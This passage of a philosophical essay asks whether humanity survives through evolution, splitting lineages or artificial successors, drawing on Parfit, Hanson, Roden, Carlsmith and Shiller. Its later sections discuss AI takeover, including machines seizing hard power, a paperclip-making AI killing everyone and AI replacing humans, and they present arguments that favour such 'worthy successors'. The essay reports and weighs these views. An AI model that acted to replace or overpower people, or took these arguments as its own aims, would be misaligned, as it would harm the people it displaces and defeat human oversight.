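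Descent and chains of small changes are also very permissive criteria. Small changes connect us, generation by generation, to ancestors that were fish. If such a chain were enough for survival, that species of fish would still survive today, as humans. We can use these two criteria to establish that a lineage has not been cut off, but not to identify when it became something new.

### Parfit on the survival of a person

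Parfit developed the idea of an overlapping chain to explain what makes someone the same person over many years. John Locke had suggested that memory does this. But people forget most of what they do, and Parfit couldn't remember putting on his shirt that morning. He therefore distinguished two relations:

- Psychological connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an earlier intention, or still having a belief or desire.
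- Psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness.

Connectedness is strong if the number of direct links over a day is at least half the number that hold every day in the lives of nearly all actual people. Parfit is strongly connected to himself yesterday, when he was strongly connected to himself the day before, and so on, but he has few direct links to himself twenty years ago. Strong connectedness is therefore not transitive, so it can't be what makes him the same person. Continuity can be, although Parfit adds that it must have the right kind of cause and must not branch.

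He then asks whether there is always a definite answer about who someone is. In his Combined Spectrum, surgeons replace some of his cells with cells like those of Greta Garbo at thirty. In the first cases they replace hardly any, and he wakes up with a few of her memories and a new liking for acting. In the last case they destroy his body and build a replica of her. He clearly survives in the first few cases but not in the last. Anyone who thinks there is always a definite answer must believe that somewhere in between, a few cells make the difference between life and death, although nobody could discover where.

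Parfit finds this harder to believe than his own view, which he calls reductionism. On that view, a person's continued existence consists in ordinary physical and psychological facts, with no soul or other extra ingredient. He calls "Will that person be me?" an empty question in the middle of the spectrum, because someone who knew which cells and memories remained would know everything about the outcome without answering it.

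Parfit's more surprising claim is that identity is not what matters in survival. In *Why Our Identity Is Not What Matters*, he imagines that surgeons divide his brain and transplant one half into the body of each of his two identical triplet brothers. Both patients wake up with his character and seem to remember his life. He would have survived if only one transplant had worked, so he asks how "a double success" could be a failure. Yet he can't be identical to both, because they are two different people, and nothing could make him one of them and not the other. He concludes that the best description is that neither is him, but that this is about as good as ordinary survival. In his view, what matters is psychological connectedness or continuity, whatever its cause, and he has it with both patients.

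Some philosophers who are sympathetic to Parfit's conclusion think his argument needs repair. In *The Unimportance of Being Any Future Person*, Gustafsson (2018) argues that it fails to refute the claim Parfit meant to attack, that what matters is being identical with someone alive at the later time. He then offers a version that he thinks succeeds.

### What carries over to a species or a society

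Reductionism about people carries over easily to groups, and is more plausible there, since few people think that a nation has a soul. Parfit (1982) compares persons with ships and nations, examples he takes from Hobbes and Hume, because he expects readers to be reductionists about those already. If a club stops meeting and some of its members start another with the same name and rules years later, there may be no answer to whether it is the same club, and nobody is troubled by this. Once we know who met, when, and under which rules, we know what happened. Similarly, we could know everything that happened to humanity even if there were no answer to whether it had survived.

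The distinction between connectedness and continuity also applies to societies and species, although the links have to be different. Members of a society can preserve memories of its past through records and teaching, and they can finish a cathedral that people planned two centuries earlier. A species has no memories or intentions, so its links would have to be inherited genes and anatomy, for example. These two sets of links can change at very different speeds. A population could keep nearly all its genes while losing its language and history, as in Frick's case of generations that each start from scratch.

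One of the main reasons for thinking that a person's survival must have a yes or no answer is that people anticipate their own future experiences. This reason doesn't apply to humanity. In an example that Parfit adapts from Bernard Williams, a surgeon tells a prisoner to expect pain throughout an operation that will also remove his memories, make him believe he is Napoleon, and give him Napoleon's character. The prisoner would still dread the pain at the end, which suggests that he expects to be there to feel it, even without any psychological continuity. Humanity has no single stream of experience, and its members die and are replaced even when nothing goes wrong. Nobody alive today expects to feel the pain of a person born in 2400, whether or not that person counts as human.

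The members of a group can also change at different rates. One part of a population might alter itself greatly while another stays as it was, so a forecaster has to say whether everyone, most people or at least one group must meet the criterion.

It is less clear whether Parfit's claim about what matters extends to groups. Morton (2018), in *Species Identity*, assumes that it does for the sake of argument and applies it to our descendants. He thinks our two core reasons to promote the interests of future humans are that they will see the world much as we do and that they will identify with us. Some descendants might do neither. Morton imagines future humans who torture children as an art form and regard us as primitive and deluded. He thinks that if they had a rival species that shared our deepest values, we should help the rivals, even though they were not descended from us.

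Morton's conclusion is about whom to help, and it doesn't follow that the rivals would be humanity. Someone could agree with him and still say that humanity had survived and become horrible. If his test were used to decide whether humanity had survived, it would require shared values rather than descent.

Morton also allows for wiser descendants whose values differ from ours but are "developments of our values". This comes close to a chain criterion for values and shares the problem of all chain criteria. Each generation could sincerely regard its morality as an improvement on its parents', and after enough generations we might find the result repellent.

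### Extinction by transformation

A species can disappear without any population dying out. Frozen Evolution's *Pseudoextinction* describes how the average form of a species gradually changes until the specialists who classify fossils decide to treat it as a new species. The original species then vanishes from the record because it has turned into another one. In philosophy, Otsuka draws a similar distinction between changing into somebody else and merely being replaced by somebody else. A species that evolves into another has changed, whereas it would have been replaced if it had died out and left its habitat to a competitor.

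Surveys about human extinction sometimes separate dying out from evolving into another species. According to an explanation of one such survey in a discussion on Daily Nous' *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?*, most of its questions are about a population that falls to zero forever and leaves no successors. Others are about "phyletic extinction", in which *Homo sapiens* becomes a new posthuman species.

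Whether a species counts as having ended through gradual change can depend on how well people know its history, even if the animals lived and died in the same way. Memorial University's *Evolutionary species and chronospecies* gives the example of a single lineage that changes from form *a* into a distinguishable form *b*. If biologists can see the connection, they assign both forms to one evolutionary species, which never ended. If the fossils are patchy, they may name two species, and *a* then undergoes a pseudoextinction.

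The two approaches give different dates even when the record is very good. Planktonic foraminifera, tiny shelled organisms that live in the sea, have left so many fossils that biologists can follow their changes closely. Many classify them into morphospecies, which they define by shape. According to *Coiling directions in the planktonic foraminifer Pulleniatina*, this chops evolving lineages into arbitrary segments, and different specialists could draw the boundaries elsewhere with equal success. *Environmental changes define ecological limits to species richness* instead uses a count of 210 lineages, designed to leave out "extinctions" that occur only because a changing line gets a new name. (The choice also affects estimates of extinction rates.)

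The most familiar definition of a species, as a group whose members can interbreed and have fertile young, is hard to apply over time. Nobody can test whether people alive today could have children with people who will live in half a million years. Even if someone could, each generation might be able to interbreed with its neighbours although the first and the last could not, as in the ten-step example but with fertility in place of traits. *Species and identity*, a philosophical paper on this definition, argues that it fails to give adequate criteria for some of the ways new species form.

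*Species delimitation based on diagnosis and monophyly* argues that we can tell living groups apart only because the forms between them have gone extinct. Humans and chimpanzees would be much harder to separate if every ancestor back to the one they share were still alive. Similarly, whether modified humans look like a distinct species in 2300 could depend on whether the groups between them and everyone else have survived.

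It is uncertain how common extinction by transformation is. *Frozen Evolution* describes it as rather rare in most groups of organisms, whereas *Forty years later*, a review of the great mass extinctions, calls the fossil record "likely replete with pseudo-extinction". The two may be counting different things, because the review includes any named group whose lineages carried on under another name, which is broader than a whole species gradually becoming a new one. According to the review, pseudo-extinction probably doesn't distort the overall pattern of extinctions much, though nobody has formally demonstrated this.

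Transformation and dying out can also happen together. Frozen Evolution describes a species divided into several populations, one of which evolves into a new species while the others die out at about the same time. In such cases, there is no sharp boundary between extinction and pseudoextinction. Something similar would happen if one country modified all its children and the rest of the world had no children. Everyone alive a century later would descend from present humans, but most of the world's family lines would have ended.

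### Were the Neanderthals lost or absorbed?

Neanderthals are the closest real case. Their lineage split from ours around 500,000 years ago, and their extinction is usually dated to about 40,000 years ago, according to Live Science's *Some of the last surviving Neanderthals were remarkably diverse*. But they had children with modern humans, and people in Eurasia still carry a small amount of their DNA.

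*Human dispersal into East Eurasia* recounts how Svante Pääbo's team sequenced about 380 base pairs of Neanderthal mitochondrial DNA and found that it fell outside the range of all living people. Mitochondrial DNA normally passes only from mothers to children, so this result couldn't rule out a Neanderthal contribution elsewhere in the genome, and researchers who later sequenced whole genomes found one. A forecaster who had answered "no" to "Do Neanderthals have living descendants?" based on the early evidence would have had to change the answer.

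Biologists still disagree about how to classify Neanderthals. As National Geographic's *The last days of the Neanderthals* explains, those who define species by interbreeding can treat them as a European subspecies that people arriving from Africa reabsorbed. Others think the physical and genetic differences were large enough to make Neanderthals a separate species. The article also says that they "disappeared without a trace", which is hard to reconcile with the first view.

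*A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* shows how Neanderthals could have been absorbed. In the model, small groups of *Homo sapiens* repeatedly join Neanderthal populations and have children there, and their genes replace nearly all the Neanderthal genes within 10,000 to 30,000 years. The arithmetic is similar to that of the ten steps. If newcomers supplied just 1% of the gene pool in each generation, for instance, less than 1% of the original genes would remain after 500 generations, or about 12,500 years.

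In Discover Magazine's *A Math Equation May Help Solve the Neanderthal Extinction Mystery*, the researchers contrast genetic dilution with "sudden extinction". If dilution happened as they describe, no population ever died out, and each generation closely resembled the one before. The Neanderthals therefore survived if survival requires only this step-by-step resemblance, but not if it requires later generations to resemble the original Neanderthals. The model shows that dilution could have been enough to explain their disappearance, not that it was the actual cause.

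Live Science's *Neanderthals didn't truly go extinct* reports a study that traces perhaps 2.5% to 3.7% of Neanderthal DNA to modern humans. This is good evidence of contact between the two groups, but it can't show what share of the last Neanderthals had children with modern humans. A few could have left DNA in us while most left no living descendants.

*Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe* tests another explanation for the Neanderthals' disappearance, that harmful mutations built up until the population failed. Late Neanderthals were not significantly worse off than early ones on any of three measures, but two of the comparisons came fairly close to the usual threshold for significance, so this is only modest evidence against genetic decline. Even if people agreed on why Neanderthals disappeared, they could still disagree about whether it was an extinction.

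Before modern humans replaced the Neanderthals, one group of Neanderthals had replaced others. According to *Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals*, most late Neanderthals in Europe came from a group that diversified in southwestern France about 65,000 years ago and then spread. People don't call this the extinction of the Neanderthals, because the newcomers were Neanderthals too. If Neanderthals and modern humans were one species, the later replacement also happened within a species.

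In one lake, invasive crayfish changed how two species of stickleback, a small fish, nested and bred, and within three years the two species had merged. Biologists call this introgressive extinction, as Smithsonian Magazine's *Extinction or Evolution?* explains. They count it as extinction, even though both species have living descendants, because the two are no longer separate.

Someone who requires only descent can say that the Neanderthals survived, if a small share of ancestry is enough, while someone who requires a distinct population with Neanderthal anatomy will say that they ended. Some of the disagreement is about facts, such as how many of the last groups interbred. But even if we knew every birth and death, people could still disagree about whether the word "survived" applies, and that would be what Parfit calls an empty question.

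### When one lineage becomes two

Suppose that settlers on Mars lose contact with Earth, and that after 200,000 years the two populations can no longer interbreed. Both descend from us without a break. If they are different species from each other, they can't both be the same species as present humans, because being the same species is transitive. The main answers to which population is humanity correspond to the answers philosophers give about Parfit's divided brain.

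One answer is that neither population is the original, which ended when it split. Parfit thinks this is the best description of his division case, and some biologists follow a similar convention, under which an ancestral species ends whenever it divides. As a definition of survival, it has the absurd consequence that survival can become less likely when each population becomes more likely to last. Suppose each population independently has a 60% chance of lasting to the date in question. If survival requires that exactly one population lasts, its probability is 48%. If each population's chance rises to 90%, the probability of survival falls to 18%, because both will probably last.

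Another answer is that humanity continues in whichever branch has changed less. Memorial University's diagram includes a species that persists unchanged after another has branched off from it, and the unchanged one would naturally keep the name. This works if people on Earth stay much as they were and people on Mars do not, but it gives no answer if both have changed equally. It also conflicts with a requirement Williams proposed for persons, that whether someone in the future is me must depend only on the relation between the two of us. Under this answer, whether the Martians are humanity would depend on what had happened to people on Earth, even if the Martians had not heard from them in 200,000 years.

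The philosopher David Lewis proposed that a person who divides was two people all along, who shared their early stages. Parfit rejects this, but it can be extended to species. If humanity later divides, two humanities would already exist, currently made up of exactly the same people. The number of humanities today would then depend on whether future settlers stay in contact.

We could also say that the two branches together are humanity. Parfit thinks that saying this about a person distorts the concept of a person too much. If someone divided into two people who then played tennis, we would have to say that one person was playing against himself without realising it. The objection is much weaker for humanity, which already consists of billions of people who mostly haven't met and who sometimes fight one another. Counting both branches as humanity is natural if the surviving entity is intelligent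 life from Earth, but harder to accept if it is a biological species.

A forecaster can avoid choosing among these answers by asking whether at least one descendant population meets the criterion. If two independent lines each have a 60% chance of meeting it, the chance that at least one does is 84%. If each has a 90% chance, it is 99%. This follows Parfit's advice to look for the relation that matters and not to worry about uniqueness. The two lines might not be independent, since a war or a hostile AI system could reach both planets, and then the combined chance would be lower.

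### Whether humanity survives in future D

In future D, ordinary reproduction turns our descendants into a different species over a million years, or about 40,000 generations of twenty-five years each. Even if every generation kept 99.99% of the remaining original traits, resemblance would fall below one half after about 173,000 years and below 2% by the end. This is an illustration and not a forecast, because natural selection can preserve useful traits for a very long time. But under a resemblance criterion, change too slow for anyone to notice could still end humanity.

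Humanity survives under a descent criterion and under any reasonable chain criterion with steps of one generation. *Homo sapiens* does not survive, because the example specifies that its descendants are a new species. No last human can be identified, so a forecaster asked about a date partway through the change would have to choose a boundary.

If survival requires an essential feature, the answer depends on how our descendants evolve. Finneron-Burns expects that a species descended from ours would probably have even higher capacities, "due to the way evolution works". But evolution favours traits that help organisms leave descendants, and intelligence may not always help. Her paper mentions Bostrom's example of humans who evolve to be very numerous but unintelligent. That could happen as gradually as any other version of future D, and would satisfy the same tests of descent and continuity.

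It therefore makes sense to combine criteria. A forecaster could require an overlapping chain from present humans, with steps of one generation, and at least one descendant population that can still reason and use complex language. Humanity then survives in future D if our descendants keep those abilities and ends if they lose them, regardless of the loss of *Homo sapiens*. Someone interested in the biological species could replace the requirement about abilities with a limit on anatomical or genetic change.

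None of this would affect a forecast for 2100 if people changed only at the speed of ordinary evolution, since that date is about three generations away. But Morton expects biotechnology to produce creatures as different from us as we are from australopithecines within a couple of centuries at most, though he offers no calculation. These creatures might resemble the later stages of future D, but the steps leading to them would be far larger. Under a chain criterion, the change could then count as the end of humanity, even though the same change spread over a million years would count as survival.

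## Deciding whether artificial successors count as survival

In future D, everyone who ever lives has parents. Uploads and AI systems are made instead, so anyone who requires unbroken descent has to decide whether making something counts as having descendants. Several other conditions appear in the literature: the successor should share our values, have experiences, be capable of acting morally, or take over only with the agreement of the people it replaces. A successor could meet one of these conditions and fail another, for example by sharing our values but feeling nothing, or by being conscious but taking over by force.

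### Descent without reproduction

The roboticist Hans Moravec popularised the idea of artificial descendants in the book *Mind Children* (1988). Moravec notes that people inherit genes but also depend on a growing stock of cultural information in nervous systems, libraries and computers, which machines do more each year to maintain. Moravec expected machines eventually to maintain, reproduce and improve themselves without help. Culture could then pass "directly from generation to generation of ever more capable intelligent machinery", and biological people would no longer be necessary.

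The economist and former AI researcher Robin Hanson argues that such machines would literally be our descendants. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), he uses "genes" to mean whatever parts of us code for our own and our descendants' behaviour, and says that most human genes in this sense have been cultural for at least ten thousand years. He argues that people are now giving AI systems tendencies to express and value things like laughter, friendship, law and liberty, and that these systems will tend to pass them on to the systems they help to build.

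Hanson defends this use of the word "descendants" in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*. In the general theory of Darwinian selection, a thing's descendants are the later, similar things it causes that tend to cause more of the same. Computer viruses, novels and pebbles that someone kicks into other pebbles therefore all qualify. Most of these lineages stop quickly or have little in common with us. Hanson thinks the descendants most worth indulging are those that inherit more of our features, need our support, do little harm to our other descendants and can spread in many circumstances.

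Causal descent is the easiest condition to check, because records would normally show who built what, but it excludes very little. It rules out aliens and the talking raccoons that might evolve after we are gone, but admits an AI that kills everyone to make paperclips. Hanson's ranking is more useful than the word "descendant" alone because it allows for degrees. *Disentangling our terminal and instrumental values*, a reply to Hanson, objects that both sides talk as if AIs will be either 100% or 0% our descendants. *Eigenism* (2026) likewise treats identity as a pattern that comes in degrees, for humans and AIs alike, and uses those degrees to tell whether an update is growth or replacement. A yes-or-no forecast based on either paper would need a threshold as arbitrary as the one in the ten-step example.

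One of Hanson's readers objected that biologists use "descendant" only for biological offspring. Another objected, more seriously, that even if the word fits, it doesn't show why we should care. Hanson's reason is that natural selection favours instincts to support your descendants, even very different ones, so fighting them would be "a huge evolutionary mistake". This assumes that we have reason to do what selection favours, which people who choose not to have children already reject.

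### Roden's test for leaving humanity

In *The Disconnection Thesis*, the philosopher David Roden (2013) proposes a formal test for when a descendant has stopped being part of humanity. He starts with what he calls the Wide Human, a network of biological people and the things they live with and depend on, such as languages, cities, farm animals and phones. Something belongs to this network as long as it depends on the network to keep functioning and contributes to it. By this standard a toothbrush is a wide human, while members of *Homo sapiens* are also "narrowly" human.

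Roden then defines descent recursively, so that it can run through any number of generations:

- Anything that results from a technically mediated process caused by part of the Wide Human is a wide human descendant.
- Anything that results from a technically mediated process caused by a wide human descendant is also one.

A wide human descendant is posthuman if and only if at least one of these is true:

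- It has ceased to belong to the Wide Human as a result of technical alteration.
- It is a wide descendant of a being that has.

The test is about independence, so a machine far cleverer than everyone alive would still be part of the network if it needed people to run its power stations. Roden noted in 2013 that existing AI failed the test because people had to build, maintain and power it. Moravec's takeover is complete at about the same point, when machines can maintain and reproduce themselves. Moravec welcomes this, whereas Roden's definition leaves open whether it would be good or bad.

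Roden does not rely on a list of essential human traits, because essential properties seem to play no role in our best scientific explanations of how living things and societies arose. He imagines beings who share thoughts directly, without language, and gradually lose the ability to have beliefs that a sentence could express. They would lose this central capacity but gain another that we have no word for. They and we might be unable to take part in each other's societies, which would be enough for a disconnection whether or not anyone considered them improved.

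The clause about descendants has the odd consequence that biological humans could count as posthuman. Suppose self-sufficient machines used stored DNA to grow biological humans a century after the last one had died. The children would have ordinary human bodies and might speak English, but they would be posthuman under Roden's test because they descended from beings that had left the network. Someone counting members of *Homo sapiens*, however, would say that the species had returned.

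The test is also hard to apply. Roden (2018), in *Disconnection at the Limit*, limits disconnection to agents, because otherwise ruins and discarded phones would count as posthuman. But he admits that the thesis "has no criteria for determining when disconnection occurs". Some agents might be so unlike us that we couldn't recognise them as agents. For machines we could recognise, a forecaster could use an observable substitute, such as whether they had run their own power plants and factories for ten years without human labour. However, this would treat a gradual process as a sudden one.

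### Inherited values, and whether our grandchildren would have them

Hanson expects AI values to stay fairly close to ours, because companies will design AI systems for jobs that humans used to do. He also argues that biological descendants wouldn't keep our values. In a 2012 comment on “Intelligence Explosion”, a paper about the dangers of AI, he argued that the concerns it raised depended little on how artificial or intelligent our descendants would be. He attributed them to accelerating change, which increases conflict between generations of any kind.

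In *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith reconstructs Hanson's argument as follows. People fear future AIs more than future humans because they think AIs are more likely to kill everyone or overthrow governments, and more likely to have values that would make the future worthless. Hanson thinks both beliefs are false. If he is right, the extra fear is only prejudice in favour of our own group.

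Carlsmith thinks the claim about AI needs more argument. Training a system to fit into the human economy doesn't show that it has values like ours, and laws that protect people might stop working once AIs hold most of the hard power. He takes the claim about humans more seriously. But if human values would drift until the future was worthless from our point of view, anyone who cares about the future would still have as much reason to worry about AI, and would also have a reason to steer human values.

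Hanson suggests that we are glad the ancient Greeks didn't make us more like themselves. Carlsmith replies that almost everyone is glad of the process that gave them their values. Even beings who wanted to maximise suffering would be glad that we hadn't interfered with the process that produced theirs. A better test is whether the Greeks would be glad if they understood what happened and thought it over. If we could persuade Aristotle that slavery is wrong, he would see that abolishing it corrected his own mistake. Hanson can't easily use this answer, because he denies that rational reflection has done much to change values. He seems to ask us to accept a future that would horrify us even if we fully understood it.

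This is the best version of the values condition. It distinguishes changes that people would endorse on reflection from changes that merely happen to them, and it resembles Morton's idea of descendants whose values are "developments of our values". It admits successors with very strange values if we would approve of how they arrived at them, and it excludes the paperclip maker. It could also exclude some purely biological futures, which is a problem for anyone who wants to count all our children's children as human.

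Nobody could apply the test directly in 2100, because many of the people whose reflection matters would be dead. An AI's own statements would be weak evidence, since it could have been trained to sound agreeable. The test also depends on our reflective judgement being the right standard for later generations. Hanson rejects this premise as favouritism towards the present, while Carlsmith accepts it but is somewhat uncomfortable with one generation controlling the values of the next.

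How much the two kinds of successor would differ is partly a factual question. *Tales from the Drift Wars*, by Frank Lantz, reports a debate in which the AI researcher Katja Grace suggests that humans have a core of values, such as experiencing happiness, that has hardly changed, and that being particular biological creatures may limit how far we can drift, whereas AI could have any values at all. Hanson answers that humans are highly plastic and that the ancients cared much less about happiness than we do. History can help settle how much human values have varied, but it provides little evidence about the range of values AI could have.

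### Experience and moral agency

Greaves's definition requires sentience, so applying it to machines requires a way to tell whether they are sentient. The philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), suggests reasoning about them as we do about other animals, and inferring that something probably has experiences like ours if it behaves much as we do because of similar cognitive processes. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that this inference fails for artificial systems and that nobody can verify their consciousness. *The human biological advantage over AI* (2025) holds that nothing without a central nervous system can ever feel. The last two positions are hard to accept together, because if we can't tell whether a machine is conscious, we should hesitate to say that it isn't.

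Shiller's inference is stronger for uploads than for AI systems in general. An upload reproduces the processes of a particular brain, so both the behaviour and its causes would be similar to ours. A system trained on human writing might describe feelings fluently even if it had none.

Public opinion wouldn't help much in deciding whether artificial successors count as survival. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) asked experts what share of citizens would believe that digital minds exist ten years after someone created the first one. The median of 51 answers was 60%, so the typical expert expected a large minority to remain unconvinced.

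A sentience requirement also has to specify which beings it covers. Greaves allows that takeover by non-sentient AI need not be a catastrophe if the AI creates many beings with good lives. A forecaster would then have to examine those beings rather than the AI. Those beings would also pass Roden's test of descent, since a wide human descendant made them. Such a future could therefore contain conscious descendants with excellent lives even though humans had not agreed to it and the AI in charge was not sentient.

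Ord's condition is moral agency, and it is easier to observe than sentience. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) proposes that an AI has its own ethics when a combination of moral reasoning, moral intentions and moral reflection explains its conduct better than its training or the rules that people imposed on it. That would exclude a system that followed its designers' rules without ever questioning them. In practice the comparison is difficult, because training shapes everything such a system does, including its reflection. (Upbringing does much the same for people.)

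*Meta-ethics and AI* also discusses philosophical zombies, hypothetical beings that function exactly as humans do but have no experiences. A zombie would pass all three tests. Some philosophers would say it still wasn't a moral subject, because owning an action requires experience. *The human biological advantage over AI* claims that even the behaviour requires feeling, because a system that can't understand fear or love can't develop a lasting ethics and is always at risk of becoming psychopathic. If that is right, moral agency requires sentience. Otherwise, a machine could meet the condition of moral agency but not that of sentience.

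### What consent adds

Unlike the other conditions, consent has little bearing on whether anything has continued. Everyone could freely agree to have no children and leave no successors, which nobody would call survival. An invader could also upload everyone by force while preserving all their memories and values. Consent does affect whether the people who were replaced were wronged. A definition could still require it, as the Manifold market does by counting only non-biological successors that people voluntarily became.

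A forecaster who counts artificial successors as survival only if people consented to being replaced has to say whose consent is necessary. Requiring unanimity would let one objector prevent eight billion uploads from counting, but requiring only a majority would let the outcome count as survival even if that majority imposed extinction on the rest. Records could show how people voted or what they signed, but it would be harder to tell whether they had a real choice. For example, someone might upload because employers no longer hired biological workers. A replacement that took several generations would also bind people born after the decision.

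### Shiller's argument for replacement

Some writers would prefer artificial successors to humans. In an exchange on Econlib (2016), Hanson rated several futures from 0 (worst) to 10 (best). He gave a 2 to a future in which humans never develop AI and eventually die out naturally, and a 5 to one that reaches emulated minds and has a decent chance of continuing further. He lowered the 5 only to 4.9 if biological humans went extinct a year after emulations arrived. On this scale, the loss of all biological humans matters a thirtieth as much as the gain from creating emulations. The blogger who asked for the ratings objected that Hanson was treating imminent human extinction as a minor drawback of progress, and would surely be horrified to see robots wipe out everyone he knew.

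Shiller gives the most careful argument for replacement. It begins with two assumptions about technology:

- We will be able to build artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way, including consciousness, creativity and the capacity for love.
- It will be comparatively easy to leave out our worst features, such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nothing can satisfy.

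Shiller then adds the Future Beneficence Principle, which says that we should make future generations much better off whenever we can do so by sacrificing relatively little, even if our choice changes who will exist. Shiller argues that this follows from a principle most people accept, that we shouldn't gain a little by making future generations much worse off. For example, continuing to warm the planet for profit would be wrong even though the people who suffered from it would owe their existence to our choice.

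Someone might accept the principle against harming but reject the one about helping. Shiller answers that the difference is hard to state when our choices determine who exists. We are then choosing between populations, not raising or lowering the well-being of particular future people, so a duty not to choose the worse-off population looks much like a duty to choose the better-off one. Nearly every large policy also has both good and bad effects in the far future, so we could hardly do anything if only the harms counted.

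The last premise is that the land, energy and effort that support human lives could support better artificial ones. Shiller concludes that once this is possible, we should "engineer the extinction of the human race" and give the resources to the new creatures. Nobody would have to die early or act against their wishes. Each generation could have fewer natural children than the one before, and the last humans would have their artificial progeny for company. Shiller claims only that this would be the good and decent thing to do, not that we would be strictly obliged to do it.

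Several of Shiller's replies to objections depend on the freedom to design:

- If struggle and imperfection make lives better, we can build creatures with exactly the imperfections that are good for them. It would be a remarkable coincidence if humans already had the ideal amount of misery.
- Medicine might perfect humans too, but starting from scratch is probably easier than repairing a body that nobody designed for repair, and human bodies would still need food and space.
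- If humans add valuable diversity to the world, artificial creatures could add more. We could also keep "a token number of human beings" in small communities.

Shiller's plan might not end the species, because it allows for token human communities. If a few thousand people remained in villages, *Homo sapiens* would survive under a plain species criterion, although some forecasters would count a population under 5,000 as extinct.

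Shiller says a sceptic can reject the argument by claiming that artificial minds are impossible, that we could never know we had made one, that something about us is irreplaceable, or that we owe little to future generations. Shiller calls doubt about whether we could know "very reasonable", but points out that this doubt avoids the moral question and might disappear as science improves. The technological assumption about vices also deserves more doubt than it gets, because it requires that we could tell which traits make a life go well and reliably build them in.

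The argument does not imply that the new creatures would *be* humanity, and Shiller calls the event extinction throughout. Someone could accept every premise, hope for replacement, and still answer "no" when asked whether humanity had survived.

### Williams and loyalty to the species

Shiller argues that we resist replacement because of an attachment we should set aside, as we would a bias in favour of our own race or sex. According to Torres, the Google co-founder Larry Page similarly accused someone who challenged his hopes for digital life of "speciesism". In *The Human Prejudice* (2006), Bernard Williams had argued against the comparison with racism.

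Williams asks why properties such as self-awareness and rationality should count morally if being human does not. Our valuing those properties can't explain the difference, because we also value human beings. Williams thinks that saying the world is simply better for containing rational creatures amounts to imagining that our abilities "are being cheered on by the universe". No such cosmic approval exists, so a preference for rationality has no firmer basis than a preference for humans.

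The philosopher Peter Singer, Williams's main opponent here, would appeal to suffering, which an ideal impartial observer would want to reduce wherever it occurred. Williams asks us to imagine taking on all the world's suffering, as such an observer supposedly does. He argues that this would be unbearable, and that anyone who acted on it would annihilate the planet if they could. He concludes that concern for other creatures makes sense only as part of human life, and that we stay sane only because we cannot care equally about everything.

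Williams then imagines benevolent and reasonable aliens who have learned to run peaceful societies. They have found that too much species pride is destabilising, so they will painlessly rid us of our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. Some people collaborate with them, while others resist under the banner "Defend humanity", appealing to loyalty to one's species, which Williams says is an ethical concept we already have. Shiller's artificial creatures could take the aliens' place, as they are also kinder and wiser than us.

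Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, defends Williams's argument against the bioethicist Julian Savulescu. Williams said that racists usually give no reasons for discriminating or give bad ones, such as supposed differences in intelligence, whereas "it's a human being" works as a reason without further support. Savulescu replies that this difference is contingent, because a racist could also treat race as a basic reason. Grau answers that Williams was describing how these attitudes actually work, and that a contingent fact about us can still be a deep one.

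Savulescu's other objection is stronger. He argues that the badness of suffering gives everyone a reason to prevent it, and that one can believe this without believing in a cosmic order. Williams's argument depends on the premise that no such reasons exist independently of what people care about, which many moral philosophers reject. Shiller's argument needs reasons of roughly this kind to persuade someone who doesn't care about the well-being of future machines.

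Even if Williams is right that loyalty to our species is legitimate, it could still give way to an enormous gain for future generations. Grau says he isn't trying to decide how much being human counts for, or when. Williams offers a possible answer to Finneron-Burns's question of what is so special about human bodies, because by "human being" he means an animal of our species. But his example involves aliens from outside humanity, and it is less clear what loyalty requires when the proposed replacement is a copy of a particular person, such as your sister.

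### Torres on extinction under another name

Torres makes a different complaint, about the meaning of "humanity", in Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*. Most of us use the word to mean *Homo sapiens*. Transhumanists (who want to use technology to transform human nature) and longtermists (who give great weight to the far future) often include any posthuman descendants with the right capacities. They can then call preventing human extinction a top priority without caring whether *Homo sapiens* disappears. Torres calls this redefinition "very sneaky indeed" and thinks it has muddled the whole public debate.

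Elon Musk, for example, posted that the real battle is between "the extinctionists and the humanists", apparently counting himself as a humanist. His company Neuralink aims to merge brains with AI. In Torres's view, Musk disagrees with Page only about what should replace us. The real humanists are those who oppose any posthuman replacing or marginalising our species in the next few centuries or millennia. (That time limit means Torres needn't object to future D, which takes a million years.)

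The charge is convincing as a point about communication, because readers who see that a philosopher wants to prevent "human extinction" will usually assume this involves keeping humans around. But Ord and Bostrom state their definitions openly, so "sneaky" is unfair to them. Torres also infers that once posthumans exist, ordinary people would probably disappear, because nobody would have a reason to keep an inferior version. Ord's wish for humanity to become something more doesn't commit him to that prediction.

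Torres's claim that replacement by artificial successors is extinction under another name assumes that "humanity" means the biological species. Bostrom and Ord reject that assumption, and Hanson would say that it excludes most of humanity's descendants. It probably matches how people ordinarily use the word, although Torres doesn't cite a survey to show this.

Torres distinguishes some of these groups by whether they require consent. Most philosophical pessimists and radical environmentalists who favour human extinction insist that it be voluntary. Torres says the view of those who want to accelerate AI is compatible with machines taking over against our will, perhaps violently. Torres cites Shiller as an example of the transhumanists and longtermists who favour our extinction, but Shiller rules out force.

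### Who held which view in 2025 and 2026

In September 2025 the New York Academy of Sciences hosted an invitation-only symposium on building a "Worthy Successor", meaning an AI so impressive that we would want it to replace us. Sigal Samuel attended and described it in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) and the accompanying newsletter, *The people who want AI to replace humanity*. The organiser, AI market researcher Dan Faggella, told the audience that consciousness may be the most precious thing in the universe and that humans may not be its best carriers. Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, though that doesn't mean they agreed with him. Former member of Congress Brad Carson came to argue that AI should remain a tool, and Faggella told him this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

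Other supporters have different successors in mind. Guillaume Verdon, who founded the "effective accelerationism" movement, has written that it has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". Hanson stressed on Faggella's interview series, The Trajectory, that a successor must be able to adapt. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Alignment and succession* describes a form of successionism that doesn't maximise any single quantity, in which a copy of the AI model Claude 3 Opus replaces every human. Spinney (2026), in *Are 'mind children' the future of reproduction?*, gives a second-hand account of a Silicon Valley dinner. The host reportedly rejoiced that the guests belonged to the last generation that would need to think about procreating biologically, because they could upload themselves instead. The host was hoping for something like future B, with the same people continuing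 in another form, whereas Faggella's worthy successor needn't include anyone alive today.

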